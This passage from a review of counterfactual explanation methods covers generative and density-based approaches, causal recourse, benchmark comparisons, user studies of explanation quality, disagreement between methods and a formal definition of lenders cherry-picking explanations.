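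An example from Joshi and colleagues shows that the decoder doesn't guarantee realism. For one credit-card customer predicted to default, Ustun and colleagues' solver recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. Revise spread the change over seven features. In its counterfactual for a neural network, the largest bill of the last six months fell from 2,240 to 1,549, but the most recent of those six bills was 2,060, which is impossible. The number of months overdue fell from 12 to 0.4, and the latest payment fell to zero. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction between the bills and suggest that searching in the original features, with explicit constraints, could solve it.

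In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) describe C-CHVAE, which needs no gradients. It searches an autoencoder's latent space in the same way that Growing Spheres searches the original features. Both methods need only the classifier's labels, but C-CHVAE must decode each sampled point before querying the classifier. If the search leaves the range of codes seen in training, the method reports that it found no counterfactual consistent with the data. Features that nobody can change, such as age, stay fixed, and the autoencoder takes them into account when it proposes values for the others.

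An artificial dataset with two features and three clusters of points shows the difference. The classifier uses only the second feature, with a threshold of 6. For points in the lower-right cluster, Growing Spheres changes only the second feature and produces counterfactuals in an empty corner. C-CHVAE produces counterfactuals in a populated region, so it must also change the first feature.

On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of three other methods, by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset. But these more realistic changes were harder to make on both datasets. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure difficulty by how many percentiles of the population a person has to move past. For example, going from a monthly income of $2,500 to $10,000 might mean moving from the 40th percentile to the 95th, a shift of 55.

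### Pulling the search towards typical or common cases

A search in the original features can also use a generative model to penalise unrealistic counterfactuals. The simplest penalty is for counterfactuals that an autoencoder trained on all classes reconstructs poorly. Van Looveren and Klaise, in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, point out that this penalty isn't enough. Suppose a model values a house at less than £500,000 and adding bedrooms lifts the valuation above that figure. The altered house still looks much like houses in general, since only one feature has changed, but it has far less floor space than other houses in the higher price range.

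Their remedy, which Delaney and colleagues tested under the name VLK, is to pull the counterfactual towards typical members of the wanted class. They use the classifier to label a sample of real cases, encode them, and average the codes of the few cases in each class that are nearest to the original input. This average is the class's prototype. The search picks the nearest prototype from another class and adds a penalty to the objective:

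θ × ‖encoder(x') − prototype‖²

If no encoder is available, a nearby real case can serve as the prototype. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) uses a similar penalty to speed up its search.

On handwritten digits, the penalty cut the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds and the number of gradient steps from 5,158 to 835. IM1, a ratio of autoencoder errors that is lower when the counterfactual more closely resembles the new class, fell from 1.56 to 1.16. The counterfactuals became less sparse. On breast-cancer data, this happened because the dataset records several measurements of each property of a cell, such as the average and the worst radius, and the penalty made them change together.

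Van Looveren and Klaise then removed the term that rewards a change in the classifier's output. For a black box, estimating that term's gradient on a 28 × 28-pixel image takes 1,568 queries per step, and without the term one query is enough. Search time fell further, to 1.9 seconds, and IM1 fell to 1.10.

PPCEF sets a minimum density instead of a target. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, estimate density with a normalising flow, a network that transforms the data reversibly into a simple bell-shaped distribution. With g for the transformation and J for the matrix of its slopes, the density of a case is:

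log p(x) = log p_bell(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. A variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the density, whereas a flow computes its own density exactly, though that density is still an estimate of the real one.

Suppose income is the only feature, with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and the flow has learned to subtract 45 and divide by 15. An income of 45 then has a density of 0.399/15, or 0.027, and an income of 90 has a density of 0.0003. With a threshold of 0.001, PPCEF would penalise the income of 90 but not the income of 45. A real flow applies a far more complicated transformation to many features at once.

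PPCEF minimises the sum of distance and two penalties, one for missing the wanted class and one for falling below the density threshold. The density penalty is zero above the threshold, so it doesn't keep pulling the counterfactual towards the most typical case, as a prototype does.

### The classifier's idea of realism or the generator's?

All these generative methods use a second model to assess realism, and that model can influence the counterfactual more than the classifier does. In C-CHVAE's artificial dataset, the classifier ignores the first feature, but the realistic counterfactual changes it. Someone comparing the two inputs would conclude that the first feature mattered. When Van Looveren and Klaise removed the prediction term, they used the classifier only to label the sample and to determine when the search should stop.

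Altmeyer and colleagues make this objection more generally. They also used Revise to turn the same 9 into a 7, and the result looked much more like a 7 than the image from Wachter's method, which had no visible change. The network assigned both images to the new class with high probability. Validity therefore doesn't show which image better represents what the network has learned about sevens, and someone who sees only the convincing one may not realise that the network would also classify a meaningless image as a 7.

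They propose two definitions. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the distribution of real cases in the wanted class. It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for that class. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness.)

A generative model can also be bad. In one example in Altmeyer's draft, Revise is used with a poorly fitted autoencoder to turn an 8 into a 3. The decoder can't produce a realistic 3, so no search of its latent space can find one. Altmeyer concedes that depending on a second model needn't be a problem when the aim is to advise someone rather than explain the classifier. That seems right, provided the person knows that some of the suggested changes may serve only to make the counterfactual realistic.

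ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals) takes its standard of realism from the classifier. The method defines the energy of an input as minus the network's logit for the wanted class. Low energy marks inputs that the network strongly associates with that class. The objective has four parts:

minimise classification loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

ECCCo's uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, as CONFEX does. The term must have a gradient, so ECCCo estimates how strongly each label belongs in the set of likely labels, adds up these values and penalises any excess over an allowance. If two labels have values of 0.9 and 0.6 and the allowance is 1, the penalty is 0.5.

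Energy is computed from the classifier, so it measures realism only as well as the classifier has learned what typical inputs look like. If the toy lender's score is the logit, energy falls without limit as income rises, and a billionaire counts as more realistic than a typical approved customer. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way without careful tuning.

Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to samples generated from the classifier. These samples start as random inputs and are repeatedly moved towards lower energy while a little noise is added. Implausibility is the counterfactual's average distance to real cases in the wanted class. The table gives both measures for Californian housing data, and lower values are better. The first classifier is a group of ordinary networks, and the second is a group of joint energy models, which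 learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches a simplified space made from the main directions of variation in the data.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
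| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Revise | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter's method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

On the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. On the joint energy models, they were far more plausible and beat those from Wachter's method on both measures. This fits the claim that ECCCo's counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier allows.

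The same table gives little support to the worry about Revise. Revise was at least as faithful as Wachter's method on both classifiers, even though it searches through a second model, and on the joint energy models it matched ECCCo. The measure also favours ECCCo, which minimises the same energy that guides the samples. On handwritten digits the differences in faithfulness were tiny, at 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for Revise with a simple network, while ECCCo's images were less plausible than those from Wachter's method. The argument that a generative model can mislead people about a classifier is sound, but these averages don't show that it often does. (Whether such scores agree with human judgement is a separate problem.)

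### Changing the classifier instead

If realistic counterfactuals depend on what the classifier has learned, one can try to teach it better. In January 2026, Altmeyer and colleagues published a method that generates counterfactuals during training and uses them to correct the network. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick some training cases, choose a different class for each at random, and draw a real case from that class.
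2. Search for a counterfactual with gradient descent, preferably using ECCCo.
3. If the search reaches the new class, adjust the network so that the real case has lower energy and the counterfactual has higher energy. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two adjustments cancel out.
4. Go back to the last point on the search path at which no feature had changed by more than a small amount. Train the network to keep giving that point its original label.

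Step 4 is adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples. It takes almost no extra work because the search has already produced the examples.

The method also makes the classifier rely less on features that people can't change. In step 3, it treats the real case and the counterfactual as having the same age, even if their ages differ, so the network has to distinguish them by other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this lowers a linear classifier's sensitivity to the protected feature, under certain assumptions about the data.

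They compared networks trained this way with networks trained the usual way on nine datasets. The table covers the five that aren't artificial. Implausibility is again a counterfactual's average distance to real cases, and cost is the distance from the original case to a counterfactual when age (or, for digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels) can't change.

| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Valid counterfactuals, before and after |
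|---|---|---|---|
| Census | −0.2% | −4% | 99% / 68% |
| Californian housing | −11% | −44% | 100% / 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 100% / 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% / 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% / 100% |

On the census data, the changes in implausibility and cost were not statistically significant. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough counterfactuals during training. Results were better on some of the artificial datasets, and implausibility fell by 59% on one of them. Improvements were mostly larger on a second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases. On the housing data, this measure improved by 63%.

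The new networks were also much harder to fool with adversarial attacks. Their ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

The fall in validity is the main drawback. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training is meant to remove meaningless, low-cost counterfactuals, and that a longer search can find more valid ones. This reply is reasonable where the lost counterfactuals were adversarial. But the averages for implausibility and cost include only valid counterfactuals, so on the credit-card data they leave out more than a quarter of the attempts with the new network. Some of the improvement may come from excluding difficult cases.

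Protecting a feature doesn't always work either. Sensitivity to age fell to zero on the credit-card data but rose on the Give Me Some Credit data, and a network that ignores age may still use a closely related feature. The method also requires control over training and produces a different classifier. A bank could use it for next year's decisions, but the new counterfactuals wouldn't explain why last year's model refused someone.

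### When one change causes another

None of these methods can tell what will happen when a person actually changes something. Suppose that every extra £1,000 of income leads the toy applicant to borrow another £100, perhaps because banks offer her more credit. A causal model writes each variable as a function of its causes plus a remainder specific to the person:

debt = 0.1 × income + u

She has an income of 30 and a debt of 2, so her u is −1. An intervention sets one variable to a new value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the variables that depend on it change. If her income rises to 40, her debt rises to 4 − 1 = 3 and her score is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The lender still refuses her, even though an income of 40 with her old debt of 2 was a valid counterfactual. She needs an income of 50, which brings her debt to 4 and her score to 3.

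If she clears her debt instead, her income stays at 30, because in this model income affects debt but debt doesn't affect income. Her score is 3 and she gets the loan. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a distance based on correlations, such as Mahalanobis distance, can't show this difference.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) apply this reasoning in *Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions*. They look for the cheapest set of actions, not the nearest changed input:

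minimise cost(a) over actions a, subject to f(x after a and its effects) = y'

The cost covers only what the person does, which in the example is a raise of 20 or a repayment of 2. The extra borrowing that follows a raise is a consequence, so it is not counted. Side effects can also help. If each extra £1,000 of income led her to borrow £100 less, a raise of about £6,700 would be enough.

The advice depends on the causal model being accurate, including its numbers. If each extra £1,000 of income leads to £150 of borrowing, not £100, she needs a raise of £40,000 instead of £20,000. Joshi and colleagues, who adapt Revise to causal models, warn that hidden causes can make such effects difficult or even impossible to identify from ordinary data. For example, wealthier patients may afford a more expensive drug, and their wealth may also affect their health in other ways.

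Wachter and colleagues reply that people who only want to check their data for errors don't need a causal model. Suppose the applicant earns £40,000 but a clerk entered £30,000. Correcting the entry doesn't lead her to borrow more, because her recorded debt of £2,000 already reflects what she earns. Her score rises to 3, so the simple counterfactual is right and the causal answer of £50,000 is wrong. A plausibility requirement could also mislead her, because a method that favours common cases may avoid her true record if few people with her income owe so little.

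## How do the methods compare on the same data, and do the scores match human judgement?

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) points out that such papers generally report an improvement on selected criteria, and that many methods, especially optimisation-based ones, include those same criteria in their objective. The papers also use different data and models, so their results are hard to combine. A benchmark avoids this problem by running every method on the same cases and models.

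### Fourteen methods on eighteen datasets

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 13 datasets for classification and five for regression, where the model predicts a number. Ten of the methods explain one case at a time. The other four search for changes that would work for a whole group, or for everyone the model turned down.

The researchers split each dataset into five parts and run the comparison five times. Each time they train the models on four parts and explain cases from the fifth. The classifiers are logistic regression and a neural network. Every method gets four main scores:

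- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that the model puts in the wanted class. In regression, the target is the original prediction plus 20% of the output's range, and the score is the average miss.
- Distance is Euclidean for numbers. For mixed data, it combines Euclidean distance with a count of changed categories, weighted by how many features of each kind there are.
- Sparsity is the share of features that change, so lower is better.
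- Plausibility is the logarithm of the counterfactual's estimated density. The estimate comes from a normalising flow, which the researchers fit separately to the cases that the model puts in each class.

No method was best on every measure. CADEX, a gradient method, found the closest counterfactuals in the main classification results but was only moderately successful at flipping the prediction on mixed data. Furman and colleagues report that Wachter's method also finds close counterfactuals, but warn that both methods may end up in regions with little data. PPCEF and C-CHVAE produced counterfactuals that were almost always valid and lay in high-density regions. DiCE changed the fewest features, followed by CEGP, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. Average run times ranged from under a second for Wachter's method to 11.7 seconds for C-CHVAE and 474.4 seconds for CEGP.

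On regression, Wachter's method came out ahead on nearly everything, but it had only one rival, which took about nine times as long.

The group results show that giving everyone the same advice can fail in most cases. "Earn £10,000 more" gets the toy applicant her loan, but someone with the same income and a debt of 4 would still score only 2. AReS, which looks for one fixed change for everyone, was valid for 17% of cases in the census data. GLANCE, which gives different advice to different groups, was about as valid as the methods that explain one case at a time.

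The CEL benchmark includes no exact solver like MACE, no genetic search that only queries the model, like CoGS, and no edits by people. Without an exact solver, it can show that CADEX finds counterfactuals closer to the original input than DiCE does, but not how far CADEX is from the minimum possible distance.

### Why the rankings depend on the measure

PPCEF's objective penalises low density, as estimated by a normalising flow. CEL also uses a normalising flow to score plausibility, so PPCEF's high score mostly confirms that it works as designed. Furman and Zięba, who helped design PPCEF, also worked on CEL. C-CHVAE did well on the same score with a different kind of generative model, which suggests that the result is not just an artefact of the flow.

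A density score also depends on how well the density model fits. Suppose the toy lender's approved customers fall into two equal groups, with incomes around 35 and around 60 and a standard deviation of 3 within each group. A single bell curve fitted to all of them is centred at 47.5, where there are almost no customers. Its density is 0.031 at an income of 47.5 and 0.019 at 35. With a separate bell curve for each group, the density is 0.00002 at 47.5 and 0.067 at 35. A counterfactual with an income of 47.5 therefore scores as more plausible than one with an income of 35 under the first model, but about 3,000 times less plausible under the second. A normalising flow is far more flexible than a single bell curve, but it is still an estimate from limited data.

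Other measures of plausibility can favour other methods. Furman and colleagues single out PPCEF and C-CHVAE for density, but conclude that SACE, Keane and Smyth's case-based method, stays closest to the data. They apparently base the conclusion about SACE on the local outlier factor, which measures how tightly neighbouring cases are packed. SACE's counterfactuals were much farther from the original input than those of the other methods.

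### What the earlier benchmarks add

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, included several methods that CEL leaves out. They ran ten algorithms on 3,925 cases from 22 datasets, always using a neural network with one hidden layer, and ranked the algorithms on each case. An algorithm that failed to flip the prediction got the worst rank.

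They then ranked the algorithms again, this time accepting only realistic counterfactuals. Numerical values had to stay within the range found in the data, and a person could have only one blood type or marital status. On three datasets, counterfactuals also had to satisfy known relationships, such as a cell's area being π times its radius squared. The table shows average ranks for six of the algorithms, where 1 is the best possible and 10 the worst.

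| Method | Euclidean distance, any valid counterfactual | Euclidean distance, realistic only | Sparsity, any valid counterfactual | Sparsity, realistic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| CADEX | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| SEDC | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| DiCE | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LORE | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| MACE | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Growing Spheres was easily the best on distance until the counterfactuals also had to be realistic. It treats every feature as an ordinary number, so it can make someone 0.4 married and 0.3 divorced. In the realism test, 77% of its counterfactuals failed, compared with 27% for CADEX.

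MACE came last on distance, even though its solver guarantees a counterfactual within a small gap of the nearest. This is most likely because it often returned no counterfactual, since it also ranked low on the share of cases solved. Mazzine and Martens used every algorithm's default settings, and they may not have measured the distance that MACE minimises. The low rank therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee, but the guarantee is little help to someone whose case the solver can't finish.

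Average distances can mislead because they leave out cases where a method finds no counterfactual. On mixed data, SEDC's realistic counterfactuals had an average distance of 2.19, compared with 11.25 for CADEX's. But SEDC found realistic counterfactuals for only 114 of 1,000 people and CADEX for 597, so CADEX's average includes many people for whom SEDC found none.

The benchmarks also contradict each other. DiCE was the sparsest method in CEL but one of the less sparse ones for Mazzine and Martens. Furman and colleagues report that Wachter's method gives close counterfactuals, but Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, found it the worst of four methods on distance, which it is designed to minimise. For a 34-year-old with diabetes, its counterfactual changed the age to 81, the body mass index to 67 and the number of pregnancies from seven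 to 17.

That result probably reflects the software or its settings more than the method. On the breast-cancer data, the average distances for Wachter's method were identical to two decimal places for a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, as were those for the prototype method. Such matches would be very unlikely if each search had followed its own model's decision boundary. They also weaken another of Moreira and colleagues' conclusions, that the type of model makes no difference to the counterfactuals.

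Their comparison of Growing Spheres with DiCE is more useful. Growing Spheres had the best distances and the sparsest counterfactuals overall, but its counterfactual for the same patient required being five years older. DiCE, which they had set to keep age and number of pregnancies fixed, produced one with a smaller skin-fold thickness. The distance and sparsity scores don't show which counterfactual is absurd.

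### Do people prefer the counterfactuals that score well?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested whether automated scores predict how people judge counterfactuals. They used the prototype method to produce counterfactuals for three datasets, on mushroom edibility, obesity levels and heart disease, then chose 85 with a wide range of scores. Each of 167 participants rated 12, so each counterfactual received about 24 ratings.

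Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers to the five questions were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. They compared this score with seven automated metrics, including sparsity, L1 distance and closeness to the training data.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, the only metric that correlated significantly with the quality score was the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from cases in its own class with its distance from cases in other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. Every other metric had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1.

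The pattern changed from one dataset to the next:

- For mushrooms, the metrics that measure the size or number of changes had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with several of the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes.
- For obesity, the diversity of the changed features, the trust score and the share of important features changed had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. The researchers take this as a preference for more comprehensive explanations.
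- For heart disease, they found no significant correlations.

The rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so the signs of the correlations support these interpretations only if the researchers reversed the scale before calculating them. With 126 combinations of dataset, metric and rating, about six correlations would look significant by chance.

Combining the metrics didn't help predict people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Random forests did best, with an average R² of −0.47, while linear regression averaged −1.25. The example they examine most closely is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best random forest used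 three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics lowered the score.

These results are good evidence against using any of the metrics in place of human judgement, but weaker evidence that the metrics are irrelevant. Each dataset contributed only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably but not one of 0.3, and far too few to fit a model with seven inputs. All the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method, and their quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, which left little variation for any metric to predict.

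A smaller study had a similar result. In the 20-person pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, people preferred the counterfactual that scored best on proximity in only 64% of cases.

### What satisfied people in CounterEval

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) made the explanations as different from one another as possible. Their dataset, CounterEval, contains 30 scenarios, such as a 31-year-old woman who would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. The scenarios came from real algorithms, but the researchers altered some to include impossible advice, contradictory changes or obvious gaps. They collected ratings from 206 people and excluded ten who failed quality checks. Each scenario's average satisfaction rating fell between 1.4 and 5.21 on a six-point scale.

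*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratings to work out what makes an explanation satisfying. It fits a linear regression that predicts satisfaction from seven other ratings by the same people. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for feasibility went with 0.36 more points of satisfaction, as did an extra point for trust, meaning the belief that the changes would bring about the outcome. An extra point for completeness went with 0.17 more. Together the seven ratings explained about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, and nearly as much in scenarios not used to fit the regression. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still explained 58%.

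This stronger result can't be fairly compared with the negative R² values for automated metrics, because the regression predicts a person's satisfaction from the same person's other answers about the same explanation. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. The first CounterEval paper similarly notes that people seem to grade explanations as a whole. Feasibility was also likely to matter because the dataset deliberately includes infeasible advice.

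Still, feasibility may help explain why the automated metrics match human judgement so poorly. None of the seven that Liedeker and colleagues tested measures whether a person could make the change, and they list this among the things current metrics miss. CounterEval's participants also found the explanations slightly too simple on average, which counts somewhat against methods that try to change as few features as possible.

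Raters also differed in their preferences. According to ERR Novaator's *Doktoritöö*, an Estonian public broadcaster's article about Domnich's doctoral thesis, people with a background in medicine or technology often preferred more detail, while trust and simplicity often mattered more to others. The statistical evidence for this is weak. Domnich and colleagues clustered participants by their ratings and compared the clusters on six characteristics. Medical background (p = 0.016) and machine-learning experience (p = 0.030) differed between clusters, but neither difference would remain significant after the usual correction for six tests.

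Because ratings are slow to collect (the questionnaire took 42 minutes on average), Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict them. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 classified average ratings as low, medium or high with 81% accuracy on six scenarios held out from training, where guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy was lowest for trust (50%) and feasibility (67%), the two ratings that matter most for satisfaction. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

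### Do counterfactuals help people predict what a model will do?

People can be satisfied with an explanation without having learned anything from it. A stricter test is to show them some of a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then ask them to predict new ones. Domnich and colleagues cite a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, in which only 21% had any user evaluation and 7% used one to compare methods.

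Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, divided 236 people into four groups and had them estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. One group saw no explanation, one saw feature importance scores, one saw ordinary counterfactuals and one saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values. For the toy applicant, an interval counterfactual might be "With your present debt, any income from 40 to 60 would have been enough."

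When participants could see the prediction and any explanation, those shown intervals estimated the true price significantly better than those shown no explanation. Those shown ordinary counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). Participants then saw only the house and had to predict the model's price, and no group did better than any other. Finally, they chose between the model's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

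Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but their data do not support so strong a claim. They found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and the estimated benefit of intervals was only about a third larger than that of ordinary counterfactuals. The better price estimates may not reflect understanding either. People made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement than when they followed the model, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow it would also have improved their estimates. No explanation helped people predict the model's price, which is the test that comes closest to measuring understanding.

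Earlier studies disagree about whether counterfactuals improve understanding and trust. Domnich and colleagues describe two of these studies. In the first, by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions. In the second, by Wang and Yin, they improved predictions but didn't reliably increase trust. Delaney and colleagues report a study of an app in which people who had seen counterfactuals predicted its later decisions better than people who had seen causal explanations or no explanation. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactuals didn't significantly improve understanding and may have made people worse at predicting outcomes than no explanation. The suggested reason is that counterfactuals draw attention to the features a person can change and away from everything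 else.

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) measured the accuracy of people's predictions and their trust and satisfaction. Röber and colleagues list it both among the studies that found an objective benefit and among those that failed to confirm one. Domnich and colleagues report that in Warren, Keane and Byrne's 2023 study of 127 participants, counterfactuals gave people a richer mental picture of the system than causal explanations did. Warren and colleagues also review an experiment in which people took longer and made more mistakes when judging whether a changed input would alter a recommendation than when predicting the recommendation itself. Reasoning about counterfactuals may therefore take more effort than everyday "if only" thoughts suggest.

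One reason to expect small effects on prediction is that a counterfactual may leave out features the model uses. The toy applicant who hears only about the income of 40 learns nothing about debt, so she can't tell that the lender would approve someone with an income of 36 and a debt of 1 (a score of 3.1). A house price that depends on ten features is even harder to predict.

Counterfactuals have helped more when there was one fault to find, as with Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. A few well-chosen examples can expose a fault like that, whereas predicting prices requires knowing how all the features combine.

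## What follows when valid counterfactuals disagree?

Different methods can give one refused applicant very different explanations of the same decision. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show this for a person in an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. Their text mentions ten algorithms, but their table lists nine, and one of these, GeCo, found no counterfactual. The other eight changed these features:

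| Method | Number of changes | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| CBR (Keane and Smyth's case-based method) | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE, for sparsity | 4 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE, for proximity | 5 | The same four and age |
| NICE, for plausibility | 7 | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
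| NICE, neighbour unchanged | 8 | The same seven and job status |
| What-If Tool | 14 | Everything, including sex |

Some of these answers contain unnecessary changes. CBR changes both the bank account and the residence time, but SEDC's answer shows that changing the bank account is enough. The version of NICE optimised for sparsity still makes four changes because it copies values from one real neighbour, who matches the applicant on bank account and other investments.

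Goethals and colleagues point out that a lender could bring any feature into the explanation by switching methods. For this applicant, that is possible only because of the What-If Tool, since the other seven methods never change sex, time at the bank, liability or account reference. Keeping a feature out is much easier, since a choice between SEDC and DiCE is enough for the lender to avoid mentioning any feature it wants to omit.

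### How often the methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, tested this on 40 datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each and explained 200 cases per model with ten counterfactual methods. They also used SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, and Anchors, which finds if-then rules that hold a prediction in place. This gave 192,000 explanations, which they compared on two main measures:

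- Feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one method leaves out of its explanation.
- Feature span is the share of features that at least one method includes.

For the toy applicant, the answers "an income of 40" and "no debt" give 100% on both measures, because each feature appears in only one answer.

Across the ten counterfactual methods, feature exclusion averaged 99.6% for both random forests and neural networks. Feature span also differed little between the models, averaging 62.1% for random forests and 63.3% for neural networks, but it ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets.

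The exclusion figure is high partly because counterfactuals change few features. The sparsity version of NICE changed about 14% of the features for the neural networks, so it left out 86% by itself. The span also depends on which methods are compared. The method that Brughmans and colleagues call GeCo changed about 74% of the features, although Schleich and colleagues' GeCo changed fewer than two features on average in their credit experiment. Brughmans and colleagues list the genetic algorithm in the DiCE software package as the code for GeCo, which may explain the difference. Four of the ten methods are versions of NICE, which probably reduces the disagreement.

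Different aims don't explain all of the disagreement, either. Four of the methods aim only for small changes, yet for the random forests, on average between 36% and 62% of the features that one of these methods changed were unchanged in another's answer.

### Why validity can't settle the choice

Two counterfactuals can differ without either being wrong, unlike two conflicting measurements of the same table's length. "An income of 40 would have been enough" and "having no debt would have been enough" are both true of the toy lender, and anyone can confirm this with two queries.

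Brughmans and colleagues write that a counterfactual explanation "cannot be wrong". That holds only for valid counterfactuals, and some methods return invalid ones. It also depends on how the explanation is worded. If an applicant would have been accepted with either an income of 40 or no debt, "you needed an income of 40" is false, and "we refused you because of your income" leaves out the debt.

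Even if everyone agrees to report only the nearest counterfactual, the toy applicant gets different advice under different distance functions. Someone has to choose the function, and in practice this is usually the organisation that made the decision.

### How a lender could exploit the choice

Engineers looking for faults in their own company's model benefit from seeing many explanations, but a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways the bank can get an explanation that suits it without changing the model or the data. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or keep rerunning a randomised method until it produces a suitable explanation. The bank might do this to hide discrimination, avoid blame or increase its profits.

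Suppose the toy lender adds one point to every man's score. The applicant is a woman, so her score is still 2. Any one of three changes would now get her the loan: an income of 40, no debt, or being a man. The lender can give her a true explanation that mentions her income but not her sex.

A lender can favour one counterfactual without picking it by hand if it follows a rule that looks neutral, such as always reporting the nearest one under Gower distance. This measure treats any change of category as large. With three features, the counterfactual with an income of 40 is at a distance of 0.03, the one with the debt cleared is at 0.07, and the one in which the applicant is a man is at 0.33. The lender would report the income counterfactual.

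### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define the practice formally. Write F for the models under consideration, A for the explanation methods, and u(x, e) for the score that the provider's criterion gives to explanation e of input x. The available explanations are:

E(x) = all explanations that a method in A gives for a model in F at x

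The provider sorts E(x) from the highest score to the lowest and breaks ties by a rule set in advance. An explanation e is cherry-picked if:

rank(e) > 1

Each random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) counts as a separate model or method.

In their example, a lender refuses a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and the best of five candidates changes only her gender and her income. To hide the role of gender, the lender instead reports one that changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. This is cherry-picking because the reported explanation changes three features, when the lender's own preference favours the one that changes two.

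The lender can then cover it up by claiming to have used a different criterion. If it scales income and age by their ranges among the candidates and measures Euclidean distance, the reported explanation ranks first, at a distance of 1.025, and the one that reveals gender is at 1.044. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out the criterion it really used.

The definition works only if the criterion is reasonable and the provider fixes it before seeing the explanations, as Hinns and colleagues assume. Otherwise, a lender whose private criterion is "never mention gender" always returns its top-ranked explanation, so it never counts as cherry-picking. The definition also ignores motives, so a provider who returns the second-best explanation because of a programming error still counts as cherry-picking.

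### Can an auditor detect it?

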